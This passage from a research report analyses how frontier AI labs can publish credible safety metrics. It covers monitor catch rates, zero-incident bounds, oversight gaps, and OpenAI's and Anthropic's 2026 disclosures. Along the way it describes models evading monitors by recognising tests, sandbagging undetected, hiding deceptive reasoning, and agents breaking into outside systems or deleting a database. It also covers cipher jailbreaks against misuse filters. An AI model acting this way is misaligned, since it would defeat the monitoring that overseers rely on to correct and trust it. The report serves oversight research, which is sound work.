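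CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, classifies costly signals by when the sender bears the cost. With a public commitment, the cost comes later, if the sender backs down. What CSET calls installment costs, such as those of continuing verification of an AI system, recur for as long as the signal lasts. A safety framework is mostly a public commitment, while a live feed is closer to a signal with installment costs, because the lab has to produce an acceptable figure every day.

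An attestation can change belief as much as a good metric if it is specific, checkable and damaging to the lab if false. Suppose a lab writes: "A monitor reads at least 95% of our agents' actions every day. An outside auditor will compare this with our logs each quarter and publish the result. If we fall short, we will suspend internal use of new models." A lab that monitors only 60% of actions can't call this true even on a generous reading, should expect the auditor to notice, and would lose internal use of new models, which it values. If 80% of safe labs and 25% of unsafe ones would sign, belief that the lab is safe rises from 50% to 76%, about as much as with the ungamed metric. Without the auditor, perhaps 70% of unsafe labs would sign, and belief would rise only to 53%. These percentages are also invented. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability"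 for how easily a company can send a signal without doing what it stands for, and the auditor reduces this.

### What a record without incidents proves

A lab may also report that its monitors have found no serious misbehaviour. Suppose a run is one task that an agent carries out from start to finish, and a fraction p of runs contains a serious event. The chance that n runs contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, which is therefore the highest rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% level after n runs without a serious event. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications from keyhole surgery. After 100 operations without a death, the true death rate could still be as high as 3%.

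The formula assumes that someone would notice every event. If a monitor has a catch rate of d, it raises an alert in a fraction p × d of runs, so zero alerts in n monitored runs give an upper bound of about

p ≤ 3 / (n × d)

With 10 million runs and a catch rate of 80%, the clean record is compatible with a rate of up to 3.75 events per 10 million runs. With a catch rate of 10%, the bound rises to about 30 events. With a catch rate of zero, the record sets no limit, although the lab's chart would show the same flat line in all three cases.

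These are upper limits, not forecasts. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% limits to be cautious can backfire when people base later decisions on them, and recommends using all the available information instead.

How much a record of no alerts should reassure an outsider depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that record is at a safe lab than at an unsafe one. For example, a safe lab might have no serious events while an unsafe one averages two in every 10 million runs. If monitors catch 80% of events, the unsafe lab has about a 20% chance of recording no alerts over 10 million runs, so a clean record should raise an outsider's belief that the lab is safe from 50% to 83%. If monitors catch 10%, the unsafe lab has an 82% chance of recording none, and belief should rise only to 55%.

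*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports a small real-world case in which a program that checked an AI agent's work for plausible-looking failures ran for twelve days and raised no alerts. The study therefore gives no figure for the share of alerts that were correct. The program ran once a day, so any failure it could recognise would have been caught within 24 hours, but the study describes that delay as a property of the schedule, "not evidence of detection". A lab that advertises a short time to detection may likewise be describing how often its monitor runs.

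### When the formula breaks down

The bound depends on three assumptions: the runs are independent, conditions stay the same, and the lab knows its monitor's catch rate.

All copies of a model share the same weights, so whatever makes one misbehave may affect the rest, and ten million runs are not ten million independent trials. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) includes an argument that relies on the number of bad actions an agent could take in one period of work. The argument fails if agents in different periods can coordinate, which the paper describes as possible even without communication, because the agents are based on the same system.

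Conditions at a lab also change with each new model or tool. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much a self-driving car's past record adds to confidence in the car after driving conditions change. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new conditions and none from the old ones, confidence was 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raised it only to about 89.9%, where it levelled off. A lab that combines failure-free runs from several models would similarly need to explain why the older models' runs still count.

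Catch rates vary with the task. *CURA* (2026) describes an alarm for agents that operate computers, which caught 61% of failures on tasks involving several applications but 22% on browser tasks. The failures were agents getting stuck rather than deceiving anyone, but the difference in catch rates still affects the bound. A clean record over 10 million runs would be consistent with up to about 5 events at the higher rate and 14 at the lower one.

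A model that hides its behaviour could break all three assumptions. If it can recognise the staged events that a lab uses to test its monitor, it may misbehave openly in the tests and carefully elsewhere. The lab could then measure a catch rate of 80% when the real rate is close to zero. The model might also behave well in every run until a particular opportunity appears, so past runs would reveal little about the next one. Kaur similarly argues that if a model adopts one strategy whenever it infers that it is in a test, more tests can reveal only that strategy. *CURA* notes that all its catch rates come from an agent that was not trying to evade the monitor. The paper recommends never training an agent against its own monitor, because the agent would learn to evade it.

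Someone can also check live figures every day and stop on a good one, whereas the 3/n formula assumes that the number of runs was fixed in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on the chance that the next run will contain a kind of failure testers haven't seen before. The bound remains valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can keep testing until it falls below a chosen level. The method can also allow for an automated judge that sometimes mislabels failures. But the basic version assumes that tests are independent and resemble the tasks the system will meet in use.

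### Why testing can't rule out rare catastrophes

A rate of 4 events per 10 million runs might be tolerable if each event were a deleted file, but not if each were a stolen set of model weights. Ruling out rarer events takes far more data. To show that fewer than one run in a billion contains a serious event, a lab that catches 80% of such events would need 3.75 billion clean runs. At a million runs a day, that would take about ten years.

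Engineers met this problem when software began to control aircraft. Regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed that an observer with no prior knowledge who has seen a program run for some time without failing should give it only a 50% chance of running that long again without failing. To have even that much confidence in a billion failure-free hours, the observer would first need to see the program run for a billion hours without failing, which would take about 114,000 years.

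Butler and Finelli reached a similar result at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, they calculated that testers running ten copies at once would wait about 114,000 years on average to see one failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would be about 114 years.

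AI labs can run many more copies than an aircraft maker could. With a million copies, the same arithmetic gives a test of about 14 months. But the copies are not independent, and the lab may replace the model before the test ends. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and note that cheaper computing has made very long tests practical. They add that the main doubt may then be whether the test setup can be trusted, including the program that decides whether a result is correct. For an AI lab, that program is often the monitor.

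Kaur finds a similar limit for safety tests with a fixed set of prompts, where a clean result is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer. Kaur compares two possible rates of harmful answers, one half the other, and starts with 50% belief in the lower rate. If the higher rate is 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts raises that belief to 93%. If the higher rate is 0.1%, the belief rises only to 56%, and at 0.01% it rises to just under 51%.

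One practical response is to expand use gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which each period of failure-free driving justifies a limited further period. This limits early exposure to an unsafe system, but it can't rule out a failure that appears only once the system has more freedom.

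### What design and early warnings can add

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) explains that aviation regulators treat the one-in-a-billion figure as a target for the argument that a design is safe, not as something anyone has measured. Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 that regulators were demanding a very low failure rate and then accepting evidence that couldn't establish it. *Design for Validation*, a NASA paper, quotes a British aviation official who conceded that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

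Evidence from design can still justify more confidence than counting alone. Littlewood and Strigini examined several sources of evidence, including a developer's record with similar products, and found that each helped only modestly. For example, an observer might start with no view of a lab's development method and then see it produce five safe models in a row. If the sixth model resembles the others, the chance that it is safe is 6/7, or 86%. The remaining 1-in-7 chance that it is unsafe is far higher than one in a billion.

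A better option is to build the system so that the software doesn't need to be so reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines, engineers could never assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so they also needed separate safety mechanisms. An AI lab can similarly run an agent on a machine with no outside network connection. The agent then can't send model weights over the internet, so nobody has to estimate how often it would try. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends combining deductive arguments for containment with statistics for the remaining risk.

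Extra layers of safeguards help less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. Two monitors that each miss 20% of bad events would together miss 4% if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that separately written programs tend to fail together because some inputs are hard for all of them. Two monitors built on similar models may likewise miss the same well-disguised sabotage.

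An argument from design is only as strong as its assumptions. If there is a 1% chance that someone has left a network connection open, the argument that agents are safe because they are isolated can't by itself support more than 99% confidence. A lab can monitor that assumption directly and publish a leading indicator, such as the share of agents that ran without network access each day.

Labs can also count minor events that may precede serious ones. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) uses trends in disengagements, the occasions when a self-driving system hands control back to a human. Disengagements are far more common than fatal crashes, so a trend shows up much sooner. An AI lab might count its agents' attempts to get around access restrictions. In medicine, Kaur writes, such substitutes must predict the outcome that matters in the population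 concerned. Serious AI incidents are still too rare for a lab to test this statistically, so the lab would have to explain how the minor event could lead to the serious one.

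## Which safety properties can be measured while a lab operates

A lab that wants to count its agents' attempts to get around access restrictions must define what counts as an attempt. An agent that can't open a file and looks for another copy may be trying to get around a restriction, or it may just have the wrong file path. If two labs define attempts differently, their counts won't be comparable.

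### What a figure has to specify

An outsider can use a figure only if the lab states the event it counts, the denominator, the data source, the interval, who computes it and its known error. "We monitor 96% of agent activity" specifies almost none of these. A complete version might read: "Between 2 and 8 November, a monitor read the full record of 96% of runs on our internal coding platform. The security team calculated this from the platform's job log. The count excludes agent runs that staff start on their own machines, which we estimate are 2% of all runs."

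The choice of denominator can change whether human intervention appears to be falling. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of how developers build and evaluate agents, gives one formula for human interventions per run and another for interventions per step. Suppose agents complete 1,000 runs of 20 steps each, and staff intervene 50 times, each time in a different run. They have intervened in 5% of runs and 0.25% of steps. A year later, agents complete 1,000 runs of 200 steps each, and staff again intervene in 50 runs, once in each. The rate per run is still 5%, which looks like steady supervision, but the rate per step has fallen to 0.025%.

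Averages over long intervals hide short failures. If coverage is 96% on 89 days of a quarter and 61% on the remaining day, the quarterly average is 95.6%.

The data source matters because records of what should happen can differ from what actually happens. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes machines that Anthropic meant to isolate during cybersecurity tests but that had live internet access because of a configuration error. A figure based on the lab's list of isolated machines would probably have counted them as isolated, whereas a program that tried to reach the internet from each machine would have found the problem. Records can also be incomplete. In their investigation of the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts.

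### Candidate metrics for seven properties

| Property | Candidate metric | Data source | What it misses | Leads or lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight of internal agents | Share of planted flaws that monitors and reviewers catch in time | Tests on the working system | Misbehaviour unlike the planted flaws | Leads |
| Human review of training code | Share of changes that an expert reviews, and defects found later | Code repository | Whether the reviewer understood the change | Review leads, defects lag |
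| Security of model weights | Share of agents with more access than their task needs, and time to detect escapes | Permission records, network logs, escape tests | Theft by people, unknown routes out | Access leads, escapes lag |
| Misuse safeguards | Share of test attacks that get through | Repeated attacks on the product | Attacks nobody has tried | Leads |
| Incident detection and reporting | Time from event to flag, review and fix | Monitor timestamps, incident log | Events nobody noticed | Lags |
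| Compute and staff given to safety | Share of research computing and of researchers | Computing schedules, payroll | Quality of the work | Leads |
| Pace of automated AI research | AI's autonomy in each kind of task | Agent logs, staff surveys | Whether automation speeds up progress | Mostly lags |

### From an agent's action to a human response

In the earlier example, a lab with 95% coverage and an 80% catch rate caught 76% of bad events, but that calculation stopped when the monitor raised a flag. Someone still has to act on the flag before the damage is done. Suppose a lab's monitor covers 99.9% of runs and flags 80% of the bad events it reads, and staff review 90% of those flags in time. The chance that the lab catches a bad event in time is then

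0.999 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 72%

Of 1,000 bad events, about 1 falls outside coverage, 200 get past the monitor and 80 wait too long for review. Coverage, at 99.9%, is the most impressive of the three figures, but improving it would help the least. Extending it to every run would let the lab review about one more event in time, while raising the monitor's catch rate to 90% would let it review about 90 more.

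That conclusion depends on bad events being no more common in the unmonitored runs. If agents complete 10 million runs, the unmonitored 0.1% is 10,000 runs, which are unlikely to be a random sample. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes labs where one monitor covers almost all internal coding activity, and the rest is mostly in custom or local set-ups. If half of all bad events happened in the unmonitored runs, the lab would catch only 36% in time but still report the same three percentages. OpenAI has reported that less than 0.1% of its agent traffic goes unmonitored, yet the monitors that read models' written reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. A lab can reduce this problem by reporting coverage separately for each kind of activity, especially for agents that can reach model weights or training systems.

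"In time" also needs a definition. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) divides the delay into three parts: from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to the start of a person's review, and from there to a fix. In one case that OpenAI disclosed, these took 15 minutes, three minutes and two and a half hours. Measuring only to the start of the review would have given a delay of 18 minutes, although the agent kept running for nearly three hours.

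Accuracy scores can also hide delay inside the monitor. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for monitors, contrasts two kinds of detection. Early detection, within three steps of the moment an agent goes wrong, scores 0.89 for early intervention. Detection that raises false alarms before that moment, and is otherwise useful only for working out what happened, scores 0.23. Standard accuracy measures don't show this difference. The benchmark's motivating case is an AI coding assistant that wiped a start-up's production database in July 2025, after actions that had looked harmless.

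Average review delays are a poor guide to how a lab would handle an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that sets off 5,000 flags at a lab whose staff review about 50 cases a week, the rate Anthropic has reported. At that rate the backlog would take 100 weeks to clear. They accept that a lab could speed up in a crisis but doubt it could speed up enough. A lab could also publish the size of its review queue and its longest delay, which would both rise as soon as reviewers fell behind.

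Multiplying three percentages also compounds their errors. A more direct method is to plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, among the agents' real work and count how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues recommend this and point out that American airport security already inserts images of fictitious weapons into screeners' live X-ray feeds. They work at Apollo Research, which attacks labs' monitors to test them and so stands to benefit from such tests, but they are right that no lab has published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

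Planting flaws gives only an estimate of the detection rate. If a lab plants 100 flaws and catches 72, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 80%. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test, so the measured rate is probably higher than the rate for real flaws. The test also covers only the kinds of flaw that the testers thought of.

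Compliance with reporting deadlines is easier to measure, but it doesn't show how quickly a lab discovers incidents. California gives labs 15 days from discovery to report an incident, and the EU's Code of Practice allows 2 to 15 days depending on severity. A lab that took two months to notice an incident and reported it the next day would still meet California's deadline. Metrics should therefore include the time from event to discovery as well as the share of reports filed on time.

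### Review, security and misuse

The share of training-code changes that a human expert reviews is easy to compute, because code repositories record who approved each change. But the share can stay the same while reviews become more superficial. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* analyses pull requests (proposed code changes that others can inspect before they are merged) in open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no detected AI use, both in early 2024 and two years later. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per thousand lines on those changes fell to 46% of their earlier rate, while the amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183%.

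Fewer comments might mean that the code had improved, and open-source projects differ from frontier labs. To find out whether review is working, a lab has to look for defects that reviewers missed. Chan and colleagues propose taking a random sample of AI-produced work and recording each defect, its severity, and whether someone found it in review before the work was used or found it later. This is slower, and people can disagree about what counts as a defect in, say, an analysis of an experiment. But unlike the review rate, it can show that reviewed work is no better than unreviewed work.

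Measuring the ways model weights could be stolen is more useful than counting thefts, because the count would normally be zero. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that evaluators examine whether agents run in sandboxes (environments that limit what a program can reach), what data can leave those sandboxes, and whether agents hold passwords or computing resources that their tasks don't require. It also suggests telling capable models to try to escape from working sandboxes, then checking whether and how quickly the lab notices. A lab could publish a daily figure for the share of agents with excess access, and publish the results of the escape tests every few weeks.

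These figures mostly concern theft by or through AI agents. They are weaker evidence about an employee with legitimate access who copies the weights, or an intruder who uses a flaw the lab doesn't know about. Written permissions can also differ from practice. Chan and colleagues warn that staff may grant exceptions easily or approve requests without looking at them, so the figure should be based on what agents could actually open.

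Misuse safeguards are the filters and refusals that stop customers from using a model for harm. A lab can test them every day by attacking its own product. The natural metric is the share of attempted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past the safeguards) that succeed, but this depends heavily on who writes the attacks. When Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their filters, the testers found ways to evade them with ciphers, as well as universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request. Before then, a fixed set of older attacks might have produced a reassuring score. A lab should therefore report how many attacks in each round were new and the success rate for those separately. Counts of banned accounts are harder to interpret, since a rise can mean more misuse or better detection.

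### Resources and the pace of research

A lab could report what share of its research computing and research staff is devoted to safety. Labs already have these records because they plan and pay for both. Deciding what counts as safety is difficult. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably might reduce the risk of misaligned behaviour, but it also improves the product. Chan and colleagues expect labs to need software that classifies computing jobs, and warn that different labs' categories may not match. Even a well-defined share measures only effort, so a lab could double it without learning anything useful.

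Outsiders have not yet managed to verify how much computing power a lab gives to safety. Pistillo and colleagues report that a check of this was planned for METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, which they call the most extensive independent assessment to date, but was dropped from the scope midway.

The pace of automated research matters because people have to oversee whatever the agents produce. Some common measures of that pace have little room left to rise. At Anthropic, for example, AI already writes more than 90% of the code that goes into use. Pistillo and colleagues prefer to rate each category of research task on a scale from 0, where AI has no part, to 5, where it works with full autonomy. They also want labs to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task, because a company-wide average could look moderate while one project already ran almost without people.

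Automation is not the same as progress, however. Anthropic said that its staff became about four times as productive with Mythos Preview, and estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guesses that making researchers' work about five times faster would be enough. The reported gain is therefore far from doubling progress by Anthropic's estimate but close by Redwood's. Measuring productivity more precisely wouldn't settle the disagreement, which is about how to convert productivity into progress.

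Outsiders can track progress in AI capabilities without a lab's internal data. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, tracks the best score on an index of AI capabilities and finds that it began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. This measure lags because models are added to the index only after a lab has built and used them. It also doesn't show what caused the acceleration, although Epoch AI notes that it roughly coincided with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering.

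### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues connect measures of oversight with measures of automation through the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs (oversight demand) and how much it gets (oversight achieved). A third quantity, oversight capacity, is the expertise, staff time and tools available. A lab with ample capacity can still have a large gap if it decides that oversight is too slow or expensive.

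Suppose 1,000 code changes a week need expert review and 900 get it. A year later, AI agents produce 5,000 such changes a week and experts review 2,000. Experts now review more than twice as many changes, but the gap between reviews needed and reviews done has grown from 100 to 3,000. Automation can also narrow the gap, because AI tools can help review changes and more capable systems may make fewer mistakes. Real oversight can't be counted in a single unit like this, so labs can only estimate the gap from several indirect measures.

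Chan and colleagues propose fourteen operational metrics. They rate each one on how feasible it is to collect and how sensitive it is, meaning how much it could reveal about a lab's secrets, weaknesses or staff.

| Metric | Evidence about | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI scores on research tasks | Automation, progress | High | Low |
| 2. AI compared with people and mixed teams | Automation, progress, demand | Moderate | Low to moderate |
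| 3. Staged attempts to subvert research | Capacity | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | Demand | High | Low to moderate |
| 5. Computing needed for a given performance | Automation, progress | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| 6. Staff views on AI use and productivity | Automation, progress, capacity | High | Low |
| 7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Automation, achieved, demand | Low to moderate | High |
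| 8. How researchers spend their time | Automation, achieved | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| 9. Defects in AI-produced work | Achieved, demand | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 10. Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Demand | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 11. Number and performance of researchers | Automation, progress, capacity, achieved | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
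| 12. Division of computing between activities | Automation | Moderate to high | High |
| 13. Computing's share of research spending | Automation | High | Moderate |
| 14. What AI may do without human approval | Automation, demand | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

None of the four highly feasible metrics measures how much oversight is achieved. The most direct measure of the oversight gap, defects in AI-produced work, is among the hardest to collect and among the more sensitive to publish. If labs choose what to publish, they will probably report much more about automation than about whether oversight is keeping up. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of the sensitive figures confidentially, including those on high-stakes decisions and subversion, and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals.

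They acknowledge that many of their metrics lag, and that change may not be gradual. If AI does every research task except choosing what to work on, people still limit the pace. Automating that last task could speed up research dramatically but would barely move the metrics. *Comprehension Audits* objects that the fourteen metrics, like the labs' own figures, come without thresholds. An outsider could watch the oversight gap grow for years without knowing when to demand a halt.

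### Fifteen questions, every 90 days

Charnock and colleagues, in the paper on internal deployments, start from what a lab should tell people. Their disclosure table has fifteen questions in four categories:

- **Capabilities:** how internal models relate to public ones and differ from them, how they score on research benchmarks, and what share of internal computing they use.
- **Usage:** which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and what share of training-pipeline changes an expert reviews.
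- **Safety mitigations:** what safeguards exist, how the lab has tried to break them, and how the models score on tests for misaligned behaviour and for how easily monitors can follow their reasoning.
- **Governance:** which uses the lab forbids, what rules and reporting channels staff have, how the lab would respond to worrying behaviour, how it updates its practices, and who has access.

Only about four of the fifteen questions call for a figure from the lab's operations, so the proposal is mostly for better attestations. Of the four questions that Charnock and colleagues would put first, three call for descriptions of which behaviours the lab monitors and how it would respond, how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models, and what safeguards are in place. The fourth calls for the share of training-pipeline changes that experts review. Charnock and colleagues chose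 these four because they expect them to be useful while placing little burden on labs. They gave lower priority to the number of models in internal use at any one time than to what those models do and how the lab monitors them.

Charnock and colleagues compromise between fixed and triggered reporting by having a lab report after any significant change, or after 90 days at the latest. A fixed schedule is simple to enforce. Reports triggered by changes would be more informative, but frequent triggers could tempt a lab to rush them. To define a significant change, Charnock and colleagues point to a proposal by Delaney and colleagues that a lab should report again when something invalidates its published safety case. A big jump in capability would require a full report, while a quarter without significant changes might need only a short confirmation. A lab would also have to report new uses in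 sensitive work, such as training or safety testing, even if the old safety case still held.

Coverage can collapse in an afternoon, so quarterly reports are far too infrequent to track it. They could still help outsiders interpret a daily feed by explaining what the lab counts, what it has changed since the last report and why a figure moved.

Charnock and colleagues also warn that labs may avoid looking closely at their own practices if they must publish what they find. They propose that labs publish summaries and give the details in confidence to regulators or trusted evaluators, but they acknowledge that a regulator could still find the practices inadequate.

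### What resists measurement

Some of the properties that matter most don't leave a reliable trace in a lab's records. Alignment is the clearest example, because logs don't record a model's motives and tests can miss them. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests failed to tell ordinary Anthropic models from one that researchers had trained to be misaligned. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds that visible signs of misalignment can disappear during training. A model may openly reason about deceiving its developers at one stage, then learn to hide that reasoning, so a test of the finished model doesn't detect it.

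The remaining evidence is indirect. Evaluators can examine versions of the model saved throughout training, which may still show warning signs. In one model's training, the share of cases in which it mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. Evaluators can also try each alignment test on models they have deliberately made misaligned, which at least shows whether the test can detect misalignment. A lab that can't show more than this has to rely on containment and monitoring, and its figures for those should count for more than its statements about the model's character.

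A lab also can't measure capabilities that nobody has tested for. A test score shows what a model did under particular conditions, and the model may do better with other tools or instructions. Tests can also become too easy. Chan and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, after which those tests could show only a minimum level of ability. A model might also deliberately underperform. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to, could do this in ways that monitors built to detect it missed. Trends in related abilities, attempts by independent teams to draw out hidden ones, and surprises in everyday use can all narrow the uncertainty, but none of them measures how much remains undiscovered.

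A daily feed also can't measure whether managers would stop a profitable project. Labs seldom face that decision, and a lab that has never faced it has no record to publish. Outsiders can instead look at past cases in which the lab gave something up. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said that it had "temporarily slowed model development" and had borne great cost and delay. That is better evidence than a promise, but the decision followed a public incident, when continuing at full speed would also have hurt the company. It provides little evidence about whether the company would stop because of an internal forecast that nobody else had seen.

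A lab can test one part of the decision, which is whether managers pay attention to what they approve. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that labs list the decisions they reserve for people, such as starting a large training run, and then plant flawed proposals from AI agents to see how often managers reject them. They cite a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option that their AI agent was secretly promoting. A high rejection rate would show that managers were paying attention, but they might still approve a dangerous project that they fully understood.

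Staff understanding is the hardest of these properties to distinguish from its proxies. *Comprehension Audits* proposes tracking how precisely people specify tasks for agents, how much they question the agents, how long they spend inspecting the results, how accurate the documentation is and how thoroughly they review code. A lab could get all five measures from its logs. But the paper says that "stable metrics are not evidence of good comprehension", and that a change in them doesn't prove bad comprehension. For example, an engineer can spend an hour inspecting a code change without understanding it, while an expert may understand it in two minutes.

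*Comprehension Audits* cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and didn't finish significantly faster on average. Questioning the developers revealed the difference in understanding, which records of completed work would not have shown. The paper therefore proposes that independent auditors ask staff to explain selected pieces of work without AI help. Because the auditors check a sample, the error can be calculated. If staff couldn't adequately explain a quarter of the lab's projects, 17 randomly chosen interviews would have a 99% chance of finding at least one such project. If the share were one in twenty, the same chance would require 90 interviews.

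## What labs have published from the inside, and what the incidents of 2026 showed

The figures that Anthropic and OpenAI have published about their research cover monitoring, the use of AI agents and the division of computing power. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that none of them measures how well staff understand the research. In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors its internal coding agents. In September it published *Research acceleration* (2026), with data on how its researchers use AI, and Anthropic released three measurements of its own. Between March and September, both companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Outsiders can use these incidents to check how much they could have learned about the danger from the published figures.

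In every case, the lab that published the figure also calculated it.

| Release | Figure | What it is a share or ratio of | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March | 99.9% monitored | Internal coding traffic | One figure, plus alerts from five months |
| OpenAI, September | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Working time in the research organisation | Snapshot from mid-August |
| OpenAI, September | Over half needed human intervention | Successful tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | Six months |
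| OpenAI, September | Astra-class computing down a further 59.2% | Processors allocated to the training workloads analysed | One week in August |
| Anthropic, September | AI leads 26% | The company's research and development work | Snapshot from August |

### What OpenAI's monitor reads

In March, OpenAI said that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model. The monitor reads an agent's whole session, including its chain of thought and actions, and OpenAI sends the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. The 30 minutes doesn't include the time reviewers take to deal with a case.

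IT Brief Australia reports that the monitor checked tens of millions of sessions over five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests. That is fewer than one moderate alert per 10,000 sessions, and there were no alerts at the highest level. In one case, an agent tried to disguise suspicious work before switching to an approach that followed the rules. OpenAI concluded that its instructions had encouraged the behaviour and reworded them, which made similar incidents rarer but did not end them.

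The absence of top-level alerts is hard to interpret without knowing the monitor's catch rate. OpenAI's evidence was that the monitor had flagged everything employees had reported independently, plus behaviour they had not reported. That is an easy test to pass, because employees report only what they notice.

A monitor read 99.9% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, but what that traffic included turned out to matter more than the percentage. Internal coding traffic is the work that staff hand to coding agents. It leaves out models in training and models taking capability tests, so the monitor's share of all agent activity at OpenAI was never 99.9%.

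It is also unclear how long the figure stayed true. In August, OpenAI wrote that before July it had been monitoring "a significant majority of internal coding agent usage", a much weaker phrase. It did not explain whether coverage had fallen since March or whether it had just chosen more cautious wording. Readers could have told which if OpenAI had published the figure every month.

### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

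An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time, so one agent that runs day and night contributes three a day. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday measures how long agents ran, not how much they achieved. The human count includes everyone in the research organisation, even people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The agent count covers most of the tools these people use.

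The ratio's growth is more informative than its level. Until June, agents' total running time was below total human working time, so the ratio more than tripled in about two and a half months. OpenAI's monitor presumably had far more to process in August than in March, and the 99.9% figure from March can't show whether it kept up.

OpenAI also reported that its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agents a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000. Experiments per active researcher reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, though the company's computing power had also grown. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output. OpenAI warned that overall research progress would probably not keep pace with these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck.

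The intervention rate comes closer to measuring oversight. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed researchers' tasks, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people still had to step in at least once. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and those may be the hardest to supervise.

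A falling intervention rate could mean that agents need less help or that staff have stopped watching closely. *Comprehension Audits* calls the rate the closest published proxy for staff understanding. But the rate can't distinguish an engineer who corrects an agent because they understand the code from one who sees an error message and tells the agent to try again.

The most unusual data concern OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service that it used for training, then restored it with more restrictions. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its chart shows a sharp fall in the computing power used for this training. These data are better evidence of a slowdown than a statement alone because they include dates and quantities that a former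 employee or an auditor could contradict.

The pause was only partial, because models in the Astra class, OpenAI's most capable at the time, continued to run. OpenAI says that most of this computing went to testing safety and security improvements, but outsiders cannot check how it classified the runs. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted Astra further because of early evidence about the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. In the following week, Astra-class computing fell by another 59.2%, while computing for other models rose by 17.2% and took up most of the freed capacity.

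OpenAI called the data a snapshot and promised only to "continue being transparent" about its progress. Days later, it repeated the figure of 3.1 in a post about what its products can do for customers. OpenAI can use the same number to warn the public about automated research and to advertise the agents doing it, so it has a commercial reason to want the number high.

### Anthropic's three measurements

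Anthropic published its measurements on 17 September. It set out its methods so that other labs could collect the same data. Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on leading labs to coordinate a slowdown, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026).

The first measurement is the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI performs. In August, Claude led 26% of the work and at least collaborated on more than 90% of it. These terms come from a scale by Epoch AI, on which AI "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. *Comprehension Audits* points out that this definition does not require the person to understand what they approve. The percentages also depend on how Anthropic divides its work into tasks and weights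 them.

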